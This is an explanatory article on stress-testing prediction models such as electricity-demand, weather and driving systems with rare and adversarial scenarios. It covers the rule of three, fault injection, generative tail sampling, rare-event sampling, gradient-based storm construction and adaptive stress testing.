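# Testing AI prediction models with extreme and adversarial scenarios before deployment

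## Why is ordinary testing not enough for a prediction model?

A prediction model is a trained system that uses known information to estimate an outcome that is not yet known. Weather services use such models to forecast storms, air traffic controllers use them to anticipate aircraft positions, and language models work by predicting the next piece of text. Before releasing a model, developers normally test it on past cases kept out of its training. These cases come mostly from ordinary conditions, so a model can score well on them and still be badly wrong in the few conditions that cause damage. In extreme and adversarial testing, developers therefore also pick or invent conditions in which they expect the model to fail.

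For example, a grid operator (the organisation that keeps electricity supply and demand in balance) has to decide a day ahead how many power plants to have ready, because electricity is hard to store on the scale of a whole region. *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England* (Ghanavati and Mosallaei, 2026) compared ten models that forecast a day's total demand across six US states. The inputs included the weather in six cities, the day of the week, holidays, recent demand and Covid case counts. It used the first 770 days of data to fit the models, the next 165 to choose settings, and the last 165 as held-out data for the final score. Testing on later days than the training days matters because a model in use never has information from the future. The best model missed actual demand by 1.87% on average.

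That is a good score from a careful test, but the held-out days ran from 24 August 2022 to 4 February 2023, which covers one autumn and most of one winter, with no spring and hardly any summer. The paper also reports that the most visible errors came on days of extreme demand, for which the model had few training examples.

### What an average can hide

Average error can hide a rare but severe failure. Two hypothetical models forecast electricity demand for 1,000 days. Model A misses by 2% every day. Model B misses by 1.9% on 999 days and by 60% on the remaining one, when a cold snap arrives and half the region loses power. B's average error is (999 × 1.9 + 60) / 1,000, or 1.96%, so an operator who chooses by average error would pick B.

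Squaring the errors before averaging them helps because it gives large misses much more weight. Ghanavati and Mosallaei use a squared measure as their main one, taking the square root at the end to return to the original units. By that measure, A scores 2% and B scores 2.68%, which correctly ranks A as better. But if the cold snap comes once in 10,000 days instead, B's score falls to 1.99% and B again ranks as better. Squaring also helps only if the test data include the bad day. If such a day comes once in 1,000, a test of 165 days has about an 85% chance of containing none.

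Average error also doesn't distinguish forecasts that are too high from those that are too low. Overestimating electricity demand wastes fuel and money, while underestimating it can cause blackouts. In *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, Hong and Lee (2026) calculated how much spare capacity an operator would need to cover 99.5% of the under-forecasts from models of Californian demand. The amount differed materially between models with similar average errors.

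When Winter Storm Elliott covered much of the United States in December 2022, grid operators' demand forecasts were off by up to 9%, against a usual target of no more than 3% (S&P Global, 2023). The official inquiry, quoted in Power Magazine, found that one operator's day-ahead forecast was as much as 11.6% too low. Alison Silverstein, a consultant who had worked for both the Texas and the federal energy regulators, told S&P Global that it was "wholly inappropriate" to judge forecasts by their average error, because the misses are what matter.

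### Point forecasts, probabilistic forecasts and the tail

A point forecast gives a single value, such as 70,000 megawatts at tomorrow's peak. A probabilistic forecast gives a range of outcomes and their probabilities, such as a 10% chance that the peak exceeds 74,000 megawatts. The width of that range is the predictive spread, which statisticians often measure by variance.

In principle, the spread of a forecast is what an operator worried about bad days needs. ERCOT (2023), the grid operator for most of Texas, describes using it during Winter Storm Elliott. ERCOT normally relies on the 50th-percentile forecast for wind and solar output, which is the middle of the range. On 22 December it switched to the 80th-percentile forecasts, which were lower and which real output was more likely to exceed. That day's 80th-percentile solar forecast was still too high, though by less than the usual one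 would have been.

A spread is only useful if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a model gives a 10% chance of a very high peak on each of many days, such a peak should occur on about one in ten of them. But calibration is also an average. If a model's 90% ranges are correct over a year, demand will still fall outside them on about 36 days, and all 36 could come in the same freezing winter. Developers can't simply push the forecasts toward caution, either. Hong and Lee found that training which stressed the high end of demand reduced large under-forecasts, but partly by inflating the forecast itself, which they call "fake safety". In one severe case, the average overshoot grew from 109 to 1,862 megawatts.

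The tail of a distribution is its rare, extreme part. Conditions, outcomes and errors each have a tail (the coldest days, the highest demand and the worst misses), and these only partly overlap. A model can forecast demand well on a record cold day and fail on a mild public holiday, so testing only the most extreme weather may not find the largest errors.

### Choosing scenarios, and deciding what counts as failure

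A scenario is a full set of input conditions, real or invented, on which someone runs a model. A representative test includes each kind of scenario as often as the testers expect it to occur in use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, shows why the proportions matter with a system that tells cats from dogs in photographs. It gets 95% of cats and 85% of dogs right. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94% accuracy, and a tester who picks the reverse reports 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a German customer can expect the system to be right 90.7% of the time.

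In an adversarial test, the testers choose scenarios because the model is likely to fail on them, so the percentage of failures doesn't show how often the model would fail in ordinary use. If 40 of 100 adversarial scenarios break a demand model, the testers have learned 40 ways in which it can fail.

Finding even one failure is valuable when that failure could outweigh a long run of successes. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car maker that decides a single accident caused by its self-driving car would cancel the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. For that company, knowing one situation in which the car crashes is valuable long before anyone can estimate how often it crashes. Wiesbrock argues that single counterexamples don't show a system to be defective, since one can always find some. That seems right for telling cats from dogs, but it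 is much less convincing in cases like the car maker's.

Both kinds of test need a failure criterion, the rule that says when an output counts as a failure, and testers have to set it before they see any results. The forecasts for Texas during Elliott show why. By S&P Global's figures, the day-ahead forecast was 8% below the actual peak on 22 December and 4% below it on the 23rd. Under a criterion of "more than 3% too low" the forecasts failed twice, under "more than 5%" once, and under "more than 10%" not at all. A criterion based on consequences would also give zero failures, because ERCOT's operating reserves never dropped below 4,052 megawatts and the first level of emergency starts at 2,300. Each of these rules is defensible, so testers who choose one afterwards can report whichever result they like. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that for language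 models, too, the scoring rule defines the event that testers count, so a stricter judge finds a higher failure rate in the same model.

### The rule of three

Suppose the testers have fixed their criterion, run a representative test of n scenarios, and found no failures. The failure rate is probably low, but it may not be zero. In 1983, James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out a simple formula for how high it could still be. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) explained the formula to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications.

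Call the chance of failure on any one scenario p. The chance of a pass is then 1 − p, and the chance of n passes in a row, if the scenarios are independent, is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean run. The formula comes from asking how large p can be while a clean run still has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

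p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a model has no failures in n trials, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper bound on its true failure rate. If the true rate were higher, n trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The approximation is good from about 30 trials upward, and even at 20 it gives 15%, where the exact bound is 14%.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to find how many tests without a failure are needed for a given tolerable failure rate. The exact counts below appear in Kaur, and *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the same figures for the two higher rates. The last column is based on a test of 2,100 scenarios, the size of the largest of the eight language-model test suites that Kaur reviewed.

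| Tolerable failure rate | Clean tests needed | Chance that a model failing at this rate passes 2,100 tests without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | practically nil |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 81% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 98% |

A few hundred ordinary tests give strong evidence about failures that happen once in a hundred uses, and Kaur objects to critics who dismiss such tests altogether.

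The difficulty is in the bottom row. Suppose a grid operator forecasts demand every hour and can tolerate one disastrous forecast in about eleven years, or roughly one in 100,000. Setting 3/n equal to 1/100,000 gives n = 300,000, which is 34 years of hourly forecasts without a single failure. For a model that makes one forecast a day, it would be about 820 years. The New England test covered 165 days, so at best it could have shown a failure rate below 1.8%, which still allows six or seven bad days a year. Nobody has 300,000 independent real situations with known outcomes to test a demand model on, even though the model could produce that many forecasts quickly.

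Simulation supplies more situations, but finding rare failures by random testing still takes many attempts. Uesato and colleagues trained an agent to keep a simulated human body standing, and it fell about once in 110,000 attempts. A tester choosing starting positions at random would need over 300,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the agent's entire training used.

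The count of 300,000 is also a minimum. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which applies the rule to systems that detect objects with laser scanners, calls it necessary but not sufficient, since any failure during the test raises the number of trials required. With one failure, the bound becomes about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 474,000 trials. A bigger worry is that the trials may not be independent, since 24 hours of one cold snap count for far fewer than 24 separate trials. Kaur gives a standard rough correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group of related tests and ρ is the correlation inside a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, 300,000 tests are equivalent to about 158,000 independent ones.

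The test must also be representative. If its mix of scenarios differs from the mix in use, a test with no failures sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use, because the failures may all occur in scenarios that the test barely covered.

People sometimes make the opposite mistake and treat the bound as an estimate, when it is a worst case compatible with the data. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) considers a new medical dye that caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. But the old dye's risk was 0.15%, and someone who had expected the new dye to be similar would then put the average risk at about 0.02%. Background knowledge can therefore justify more confidence than a clean test alone. For a prediction model, that confidence depends on how good the reasons are for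 expecting the new model to resemble the old one, or next winter to resemble earlier ones.

### Rare events, gray swans and events nobody has thought of

Some extreme events, such as a once-a-decade cold spell, are scarce in the data. A long enough record contains a few, and a representative test will eventually include them.

A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically plausible but absent, or almost absent, from the record. Testers have to construct such events because sampling past data cannot be relied on to produce them. A model may also fail on a gray swan without any warning in its output. When Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed all strong tropical cyclones from a weather model's training data, the model confidently forecast mild conditions as a top-category storm approached. Winter Storm Elliott was something like a gray swan for PJM, a large grid operator in the eastern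 United States. Temperatures in parts of its region fell by 29 degrees Fahrenheit in 12 hours, compared with PJM's previous record of 22. PJM said afterwards that its forecasting model "had never seen the conditions".

Planners can know that a gray swan is possible and still underestimate its size. ERCOT had an extreme scenario for winter demand before the freeze of February 2021. According to a later analysis cited in *Optimized SVR Framework for Electric Load Forecasting* (2025), that winter's peak demand exceeded the scenario by 15 gigawatts, or 22%.

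Finally, there are events that nobody has thought of. ERCOT had one during Elliott. An update to its forecasting software, in use since 6 December, had changed how the models handled holidays, and they began to subtract the usual Christmas dip in demand twice. The storm then pushed demand to a winter record. Staff saw that the forecasts were too low and switched to backup models, whose forecasts were also too low, though less so. The vendor denied that the software was at fault and said that ERCOT hadn't had time to test the changes thoroughly. No list of extreme weather scenarios would have included this event, but running the new version on a few past Christmases might well have exposed the problem. Which events belong in this category depends on what the testers have thought of, since an event can be tested like any other scenario once someone has described it.

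### The test cycle

"Chaos generation" is a loose term for deliberately creating disordered or unlikely conditions. In model testing, it means creating extreme scenarios to run the model on. It need not involve the mathematical theory of chaos.

Making the scenarios is the first step of a cycle:

1. **Produce scenarios.** Testers alter past events, simulate new ones, or go looking for weak points. A red team, a group of people whose assigned job is to make the system fail, can do the looking, and so can a failure search, an automated hunt for scenarios that meet the failure criterion.
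2. **Run the model** on each scenario and record its forecast, including the predictive spread if it gives one.
3. **Judge the output** against the failure criterion. This is harder than it sounds, because an invented storm has no recorded demand to compare with. The testers need a substitute for the right answer, such as a trusted simulator or a rule that any sensible forecast must obey.
4. **Retrain** the model with the failures added to its training data.
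5. **Test again**, on the ordinary held-out data as well, in case the model has got worse at everyday conditions.

The last step needs fresh scenarios. Uesato and colleagues point out that an agent may learn to handle the cases it trained on while other failures remain. In one of their experiments, the finished agent no longer fell from any of the starting positions that had caused falls during training, but it still fell from others.

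## How are extreme but plausible scenarios made?

An extreme scenario is worth running only if there is some reason to think it could happen, and it is more useful if the testers also know roughly how often. If a demand model gives a useless forecast after receiving a temperature of 400 degrees, the testers learn very little. The methods below differ a lot on both counts. They range from the crudest, which corrupts a model's inputs at random, to the most guided, which calculates which small changes to today's atmosphere would bring a hurricane ashore in two days.

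### Breaking the inputs

In fault injection, testers deliberately drop, delay or corrupt part of what a system receives and watch what happens. The best-known version is chaos engineering, which Netflix developed after moving its streaming service to rented servers in Amazon's data centres, where any server can fail without warning. Netflix (2011) described a program called Chaos Monkey that switched off live servers at random. The post compares this to puncturing your own tyre once a week to check that the spare is inflated and that you remember how to fit it. Chaos Monkey ran during business hours with engineers standing by, so that the same failure at 3 am on a Sunday would do no harm.

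Servers that keep running but answer late or sometimes return errors are harder to detect and survive than servers that stop completely, according to an account of the programme in ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers. Netflix therefore added Latency Monkey, which delays messages instead of stopping them. Prediction models are also vulnerable to faults that are hard to detect. A missing temperature reading usually sets off an alarm, but a thermometer stuck at yesterday's value produces data that looks normal.

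In *Chaos Engineering*, Basiri, Behnam and colleagues (2017) turned the practice into an experimental method. Engineers choose one measure of normal operation, which at Netflix was the number of people starting a video each second. They predict that it will hold steady, inject a fault for a small share of users, and compare those users with a control group. The faults include killing servers, delaying or failing requests between services, and simulating an outage of a whole Amazon region, since Netflix cannot switch one off.

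Basiri and colleagues' rule for plausibility is to "vary real-world events". Testers should choose inputs that could occur in use, and past outages are an obvious place to start. Small faults deserve as much attention as dramatic ones. Basiri and colleagues cite a finding that 92% of catastrophic system failures came from mishandling non-fatal errors.

One of their principles, that experiments should run on the live system, doesn't carry over to testing before release. They want this because no test copy reproduces everything about the live system, but an unreleased model has no live system, so its developers have to use a copy or a simulator. A compromise is to simulate the world but run the model on the hardware it will use in service.

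Yuan and Kurdahi (2026), in *FaultGene*, tested self-driving software by injecting faults: late or missing camera frames, cameras knocked slightly out of position, and flipped bits in the processor. A simulator supplied the road, traffic and camera images, while the driving software ran on the kind of small computer a car would carry. Writing such tests by hand is slow, so they trained a language model to write them. The model takes an ordinary driving scenario and a description of a fault, and writes a program that combines the two.

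When Yuan and Kurdahi asked an untuned language model to write scenarios as programs in a single attempt, only about 55% compiled and ran to the end. Some of the rest were physically impossible because they started with two cars in the same space. During tuning, Yuan and Kurdahi sent back any scenario that changed the road or the intended manoeuvre, or that ended trivially, such as in a traffic deadlock. The share that worked rose to about 89%.

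The table gives the percentage of runs in which the car completed its task as the camera lost more frames. The first figure in each cell comes from hand-built tests and the second from generated ones.

| Manoeuvre | 1% of frames lost | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following another vehicle | 99.6 / 97.9 | 99.6 / 96.1 | 97.9 / 95.9 | 94.2 / 92.4 |
| Turning on a sharp curve | 100 / 99.6 | 99.6 / 98.6 | 96.3 / 94.8 | 88.8 / 86.2 |
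| Overtaking | 97.1 / 94.8 | 87.5 / 85.3 | 73.8 / 71.7 | 54.6 / 62.3 |

Losing a tenth of the frames hardly matters when the software is following another car, but it ruins roughly four in ten attempts to overtake. A tester who injected faults only into easy driving would have concluded that the software tolerates them well. Testers therefore have to test faults in combination with different situations, so the number of tests grows quickly and automation is attractive. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that automation cuts the time to prepare each type of fault from twelve hours to ten minutes. The whole campaign gets only about twice as fast, though, because the runs take as long as before.

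The testers chose the fault rate, so these percentages don't show how likely the faults are in practice. Yuan and Kurdahi also rejected scenarios in which the fault did no visible harm, and sometimes asked for a more severe fault, so their figures may not match the same fault's effect on an ordinary drive. For common faults, a company that logs how often its sensors drop out can easily weight the results by that frequency.

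### Steering a generative model towards the tail

Fault injection corrupts a model's input data without changing the events the data describe. Testers therefore need to create scenarios with more severe storms to find out how the model performs in them.

A generative model learns from examples and produces new ones that resemble them. One older design, the generative adversarial network (GAN), trains two neural networks against each other. The generator produces examples, such as rainfall maps, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator improves until the discriminator has difficulty telling them apart. A generative model trained in the usual way mostly produces ordinary days. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) explains that this happens because there are few extreme examples to learn from and the training score depends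 mainly on the bulk of the data.

Bhatia, Jain and Hooi (2020), in *ExGAN*, found a way to push a GAN outwards. They had seven years of daily rainfall maps of the United States, and measured how extreme a day was by its total rainfall. Their procedure moves the training data towards the tail in rounds:

1. Train a GAN on the current data.
2. Keep only the wettest 75% of the real days that are left.
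3. Have the GAN produce new maps, keep the wettest 75% of those, and use them to bring the dataset back to its original size.
4. Repeat, ten times in all.

After ten rounds, the share of real days left is 0.75^10, or 5.6%, which is roughly 140 of some 2,550 days. The rest of the training data is synthetic, so by the end the generator is learning about heavy rain mainly from the output of its own earlier versions. The gradual approach does help, though. When Bhatia and colleagues made a similar overall shift in two large steps instead of ten small ones, the generated maps resembled the real extremes less closely.

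The method also lets a user ask for a day of a given rarity. For this it relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with tails. For a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high threshold approximately follow a single family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how slowly the tail decays. Suppose a tester wants a day so wet that only one day in 1,000 is wetter. The shifted data contain only the wettest 5.6% of days or their synthetic equivalents, so the matching probability within them is 0.001/0.056, or about one in 56. The fitted curve converts this probability into a rainfall total, and the generator produces a map with roughly that total, missing it by 3% on average.

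Bhatia and colleagues compared ExGAN with an ordinary GAN that kept producing maps until one was wet enough. For 100 maps at the one-in-100 level, the ordinary GAN took 7.6 seconds and ExGAN took 0.002 seconds. At the one-in-1,000 level, the ordinary GAN produced nothing suitable in an hour, while ExGAN still took 0.002 seconds. These times exclude training.

ExGAN attaches a shaky probability to its scenarios. The probability applies only to the day's total rainfall and comes from a curve fitted to seven years of data. Whether a city floods depends on where the rain falls, and ExGAN keeps that pattern plausible only by making it resemble real maps, without using physics. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* warns that methods of this kind can get the tail of each variable right without guaranteeing that the extremes combine correctly. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge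 that ExGAN has no theoretical guarantees.

More extreme output isn't necessarily more realistic. *E4GEN* (2026) examined a generative model that used heavy-tailed random noise to produce more extremes. The model's output had a heavier tail than the real data, but it became less varied as the most common shape of extreme event grew from 60% to 80% of the total. A tester using that model would get many extreme scenarios, but too many of them would have the same shape.

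A stronger check is to withhold the most extreme real events from training and see whether the generator can produce similar ones. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) did this with a model called StormGen, withholding the 96 most extreme storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then produced 32 versions of each, which covered the range of long, intense storms missing from the training data. It received the first rainfall of each withheld storm and an instruction to produce an extreme one, which made the test easier. Its rarity classes are also fractions of a storm catalogue, so they don't show how many years pass between such storms.

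Generated scenarios can look realistic and still contain physical errors. In *Extremes on Rewind*, Lin, Chien and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 different 66-hour histories that all end in the same extreme. They used a diffusion model, a newer kind of generator that turns random noise into data step by step. One of their cases was the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America. The real heatwave built up rapidly, but all 1,000 generated versions started too warm and stayed roughly level. These scenarios would therefore leave out the difficult part of the test for a model meant to forecast the build-up.

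### Copying the simulations that are heading for an extreme

A physics-based simulator avoids many of these errors because each state of the atmosphere has to follow from the one before. But producing rare events this way takes a lot of computation. To see a few once-in-a-thousand-years heatwaves, a tester would have to simulate many thousands of years and discard nearly all of them.

Rare-event sampling uses computing time more selectively. It runs many simulations side by side, pauses them at intervals, copies those that seem to be heading for the extreme and drops the others. It can be hard to tell which ones to copy. The current temperature is a good guide to a hot season but a poor guide to a week-long heatwave, because the weather pattern that causes the heatwave may arrive only days beforehand.

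Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used an AI forecast as the guide. Their simulator was PlaSim, a fairly simple climate model, and their target was a very hot week at the start of August over France or the US Midwest. The method, AI+RES, works as follows:

1. Train an AI weather model on 100 years of PlaSim output, so that it can forecast PlaSim's weather cheaply.
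2. Start 400 PlaSim simulations on 2 July, with slightly different initial conditions.
3. Pause every five days. From each simulation, run 100 AI forecasts to the target week, and use their average temperature as that simulation's score.
4. Copy simulations with high scores and drop those with low scores, keeping the total at 400. The early rounds skip this step, to give the simulations time to drift apart.
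5. Nudge the surface pressure in each copy very slightly. The atmosphere is chaotic, so the copies soon diverge.
6. Record a weight for every simulation that cancels the effect of the copying.

The weights make it possible to estimate the probability of the extreme. If the method turns one simulation into four, each of the four should carry a quarter of the original's weight. Suppose 40 of the final 400 simulations reach the extreme, and each carries a hundredth of the weight of an ordinary run. The estimated probability is then 40 × 0.01 / 400, or one in 1,000, even though one in ten of the simulations reached the extreme.

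PlaSim takes little enough compute that Lancelin and colleagues could check the method directly by running 50,000 ordinary simulations. AI+RES matched their results for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, the limit of the check. Estimates from 400 ordinary simulations were accurate only up to about once in 50 years. Rare-event sampling with current temperature as the score gave estimates that levelled off beyond about once in 100 years, wrongly implying that heatwaves could get no hotter. A curve fitted using extreme value theory included the right answer, but its uncertainty range was up to four times as wide for heatwaves expected about once in 10,000 years. It also doesn't produce simulated weather on which to test a model.

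For heatwaves expected once in 10,000 years, AI+RES was more than 100 times as efficient as ordinary simulation, except in the precision of the probability estimate for France. There, the gain peaked at 25 times and fell to about 10 times for the rarest events. Lancelin and colleagues attribute this drop mostly to sampling error.

When the AI model was used alone to produce 50,000 simulations, it got the frequency of heatwaves wrong even at the scale of decades. It was still good enough to rank PlaSim's simulations, which was all the method needed it to do. The heatwaves remain plausible because they come from PlaSim.

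This is the only one of the four methods that produces both a full scenario and a tested probability. In principle, testers can also use the weights to estimate how often a prediction model would fail. They run the model on every weighted scenario, apply the failure criterion, and add up the weights of the failures. However, the accuracy of this estimate depends on the simulator. Lancelin and colleagues did not examine how well PlaSim's rare events match real ones, and an event that occurs once in 10,000 PlaSim years could be much more or less common on Earth.

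### Working backwards from the disaster

Rare-event sampling still relies on extremes arising by chance, but with a differentiable weather model, testers can search for them directly. They calculate how a small change in any part of the starting weather would alter the forecast, then change the starting weather in small steps that make the outcome more extreme. Developers normally use this method, called gradient descent, to adjust a model during training, but here the model stays fixed and only the starting weather changes.

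In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used NeuralGCM to turn ordinary hurricanes into copies of Sandy, which made an unusual westward turn in 2012 and struck the East Coast of the United States. Their main example was Fiona, which followed a more typical path north to Nova Scotia in 2022. NeuralGCM combines a conventional physics solver with a neural network for processes that the solver leaves out.

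The search minimises a single number, the loss. With simplified symbols, it is

J = (h − g)² + (a/N) Σ(T − T₀)² + (b/N) Σ(h₁ − h₀)²

- **(h − g)²** is the goal. The forecast is for 48 hours ahead, at a point close to where Sandy came ashore, and h is the height there of the surface on which air pressure equals 1,000 hectopascals (hPa). The deeper the storm, the lower that surface. The target g is −1,000 metres, which describes an extremely deep storm.
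- **(a/N) Σ(T − T₀)²** penalises departures from the real weather. T is the altered starting temperature at each of N points, and T₀ is the temperature in ERA5, a standard reconstruction of past weather. The weight a sets how much the search has to "pay" for each change.
- **(b/N) Σ(h₁ − h₀)²** penalises sudden jumps. It compares the starting heights with those one hour into the forecast. Without it, the search fills the starting weather with noise that dies away almost at once.

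Hakim and Agrawal ran 1,000 rounds of adjustment. The first 200 or so moved the forecast storm from Nova Scotia to the target, and the rest mainly lowered its central pressure. Fiona's central pressure was 976 hPa in the control forecast, which began from the unaltered weather, and 919 hPa in the altered forecast, lower than Sandy's 940 hPa. Most of the effect came from changes outside the hurricane, especially to a southward dip in the jet stream, called a trough, that then merged with the storm. The same settings turned four other Atlantic hurricanes into Sandy-like storms with central pressures of 922 to 936 hPa.

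The 919 hPa storm weakened only to 929 hPa in the finest-resolution version of NeuralGCM, which supports its plausibility. The trough is less plausible. Its coldest air reached −22°C, while the record low at a nearby weather station for that date and hour, going back to 1963, is −21°C. The model is also too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. Its control forecast put Fiona at 976 hPa or weaker when the real storm was at about 930 to 935 hPa, so 919 hPa is not a precise estimate of how deep such a storm could get.

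The method doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is. As a rough check, Hakim and Agrawal ran 1,000 forecasts in which they randomly changed the starting temperatures by similar amounts, and none came close to the altered storm in position or strength. By the rule of three, the chance is below about 0.3% for random changes of that kind. It could be far lower, and real weather doesn't follow the same distribution as these random changes.

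Whittaker and Di Luca (2025), in *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models*, had earlier used much the same method to make a hotter version of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave. Their loss function rewarded high average temperatures over five days and penalised changes to the starting weather eight days before the peak. After 75 rounds, the result was 3.7°C hotter than the most extreme of 75 ordinary runs of the model. This figure does not measure the difference from the real heatwave, whose peak the model underestimated by about 6°C when forecasting from eight days ahead.

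Whittaker and Di Luca checked plausibility by comparing the size of their changes with the variation among the 75 ordinary runs. The largest temperature change was about 5°C, compared with a range of 7.6°C in those runs. They think their result is probably conservative because NeuralGCM doesn't model how dry soil worsens heatwaves. They also recommend testing the altered starting weather in a conventional forecasting model.

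Gradient descent can exploit the quirks of the model it runs through. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted starting conditions so that an AI model, GraphCast, would follow the real weather more closely. GraphCast's error fell by 79%, but the same starting conditions reduced the error of another AI model, Pangu-Weather, by only 14%. When they accepted only changes that improved both models' forecasts, the reductions were 31% for GraphCast and 21% for Pangu-Weather. They were fitting real weather, but the same precaution would suit extreme scenarios. Testers would keep a change only if a second model also produced the extreme event. The scenario might still be unrealistic, because models can share errors.

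Lin and colleagues point out that the search also stays close to the one real weather state it started from, so it misses other routes to the same disaster. If testers use the gradient to increase a prediction model's error instead of making the weather more extreme, the method becomes a failure search with the same weakness.

### Choosing how extreme to go

In the Fiona experiment, the weight on changes to the starting temperatures works as a dial between extremity and plausibility. Hakim and Agrawal tried a range of settings:

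| Penalty weight, relative to the standard setting | Lowest central pressure |
|---|---|
| None | 896 hPa |
| 1 | 919 hPa |
| 5 | 940 hPa |
| 10 | 950 hPa |
| Infinite (no change allowed) | 976 hPa |

Without a penalty, the search can change the starting weather by any amount, and nothing in the loss ties the storm to any weather that has occurred. An infinite penalty prevents any change, so the search returns the ordinary forecast. Hakim and Agrawal say that the choice of penalty between these extremes is arbitrary and left to the user.

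Since no setting is correct, testers would do better to run the whole range than to pick one storm, and to report the weight at which the prediction model first fails. The 940 hPa storm is a useful marker because a model that fails there has failed on a storm about as deep as Sandy, which has already struck that coast. If the model fails only at 896 hPa, the testers first need to find out whether such a storm is possible.

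## How do you find the scenarios that break a particular model?

Testers can start from a model's failure and work back to conditions that would cause it, instead of making conditions more extreme until the model fails. Bank supervisors also use this approach, which they call reverse stress testing.

In an ordinary stress test, such as the one the European Banking Authority leads every two years, all banks face the same scenario and the supervisor measures how much capital each would lose. The 2026 exercise in ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* fixed the loss instead. Each of 110 banks had to invent a geopolitical scenario that would cut its core capital ratio (its best-quality capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets) by 3 percentage points, for instance from 16% to 13%. Each bank's scenario depends on its own business, so the exercise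 can expose a weakness that a shared scenario would miss.

ABBL, Luxembourg's banking association, reported that the banks often chose military conflicts and disruption to supply chains and energy. But Pielichata (2026) reported in *Crisis?* that some concentrated mainly on tariffs. ECB Banking Supervision also wanted more consistency between the scenarios banks described and the losses they calculated from them. People who work backwards from a loss by hand may consider only the causes already on their minds, and they can make mistakes in working out how a cause leads to the loss.

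Testers can automate much of the search for scenarios that break a prediction model by having a computer run the model on thousands of scenarios and use each result to choose the next. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) test collision-avoidance software for ships and distinguish three aims: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the overall probability of failure. A method that does well on one of these can do badly on the others.

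### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. Researchers were applying it to aircraft collision-avoidance systems by 2015. A simulator feeds the system a series of disturbances, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors. A reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, selects the disturbances. The algorithm requires the system's outputs and the probability of each disturbance, but no information about how the system works inside.

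Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, give the standard reward:

- **At each step before the end:** log p, where p is the probability of the disturbance chosen.
- **At the end, if the system has failed:** a fixed bonus, which testers generally set to zero.
- **At the end, if the system has not failed:** −d, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how far the run was from a failure.

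The algorithm searches for the run with the highest sum of these rewards. Adding the logarithms of the step probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, and that product is the probability of the whole sequence. Among runs that end in failure, the one with the highest total is therefore the most likely.

Suppose that two sequences of disturbances both break a model. One contains three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, and the other contains two with a probability of 0.01 each. Ignoring the steps at which nothing unusual happens, the totals with natural logarithms are

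3 × ln 0.1 = −6.9 and 2 × ln 0.01 = −9.2

The first total is higher, so the algorithm favours the first sequence even though it requires more things to go wrong. The first sequence has a probability of one in 1,000, compared with one in 10,000 for the other.

The miss distance guides the search before it has found any failure, because a near miss scores better than a wide one. Testers have to scale it carefully. If a run with no disturbances has a miss distance of 5, its total is about −5, which is higher than the −6.9 of the most likely failure. The search would then settle on undisturbed runs instead of failures.

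### An aircraft trajectory predictor

Moss and colleagues tested the trajectory predictor in a commercial flight management system that was still in development. The predictor turns a flight plan into a detailed path, which another component uses to work out commands for the autopilot. The developers already checked the predictor against a database of real routes, and Moss and colleagues wanted to find failures that those checks had missed.

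The search varied flight plans from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Each plan had 12 waypoints (the map positions that define a route), with a wind speed and direction at each one. An expert set the probability distributions for the direction and distance from one waypoint to the next, with an average distance of 50 nautical miles. The distribution of winds came from weather observations.

Nobody had a correct path to compare with the output for these invented flights, so the failure criterion was a consistency check. When the predicted path includes a turn, the length of the arc should equal its angle multiplied by its radius. A run counted as a failure if the predictor's stated arc length differed from this product by more than 10 feet. The miss distance was

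d = 100 × ln(10 / largest discrepancy in feet)

This is zero at the threshold, about 230 for a discrepancy of one foot and about −230 for a discrepancy of 100 feet.

The predictor needs a complete flight plan before it can produce a path, so Moss and colleagues gave the whole reward at the end of each run. The reward was log p − d, multiplied by 100 if the run failed. This shifts the search toward severe failures and away from slight ones. A severe failure gets a higher reward than a slight one of equal probability, and a slight failure can score much worse than most runs that pass. For example, if log p is −200 and d is −50, the reward for the failure is −15,000.

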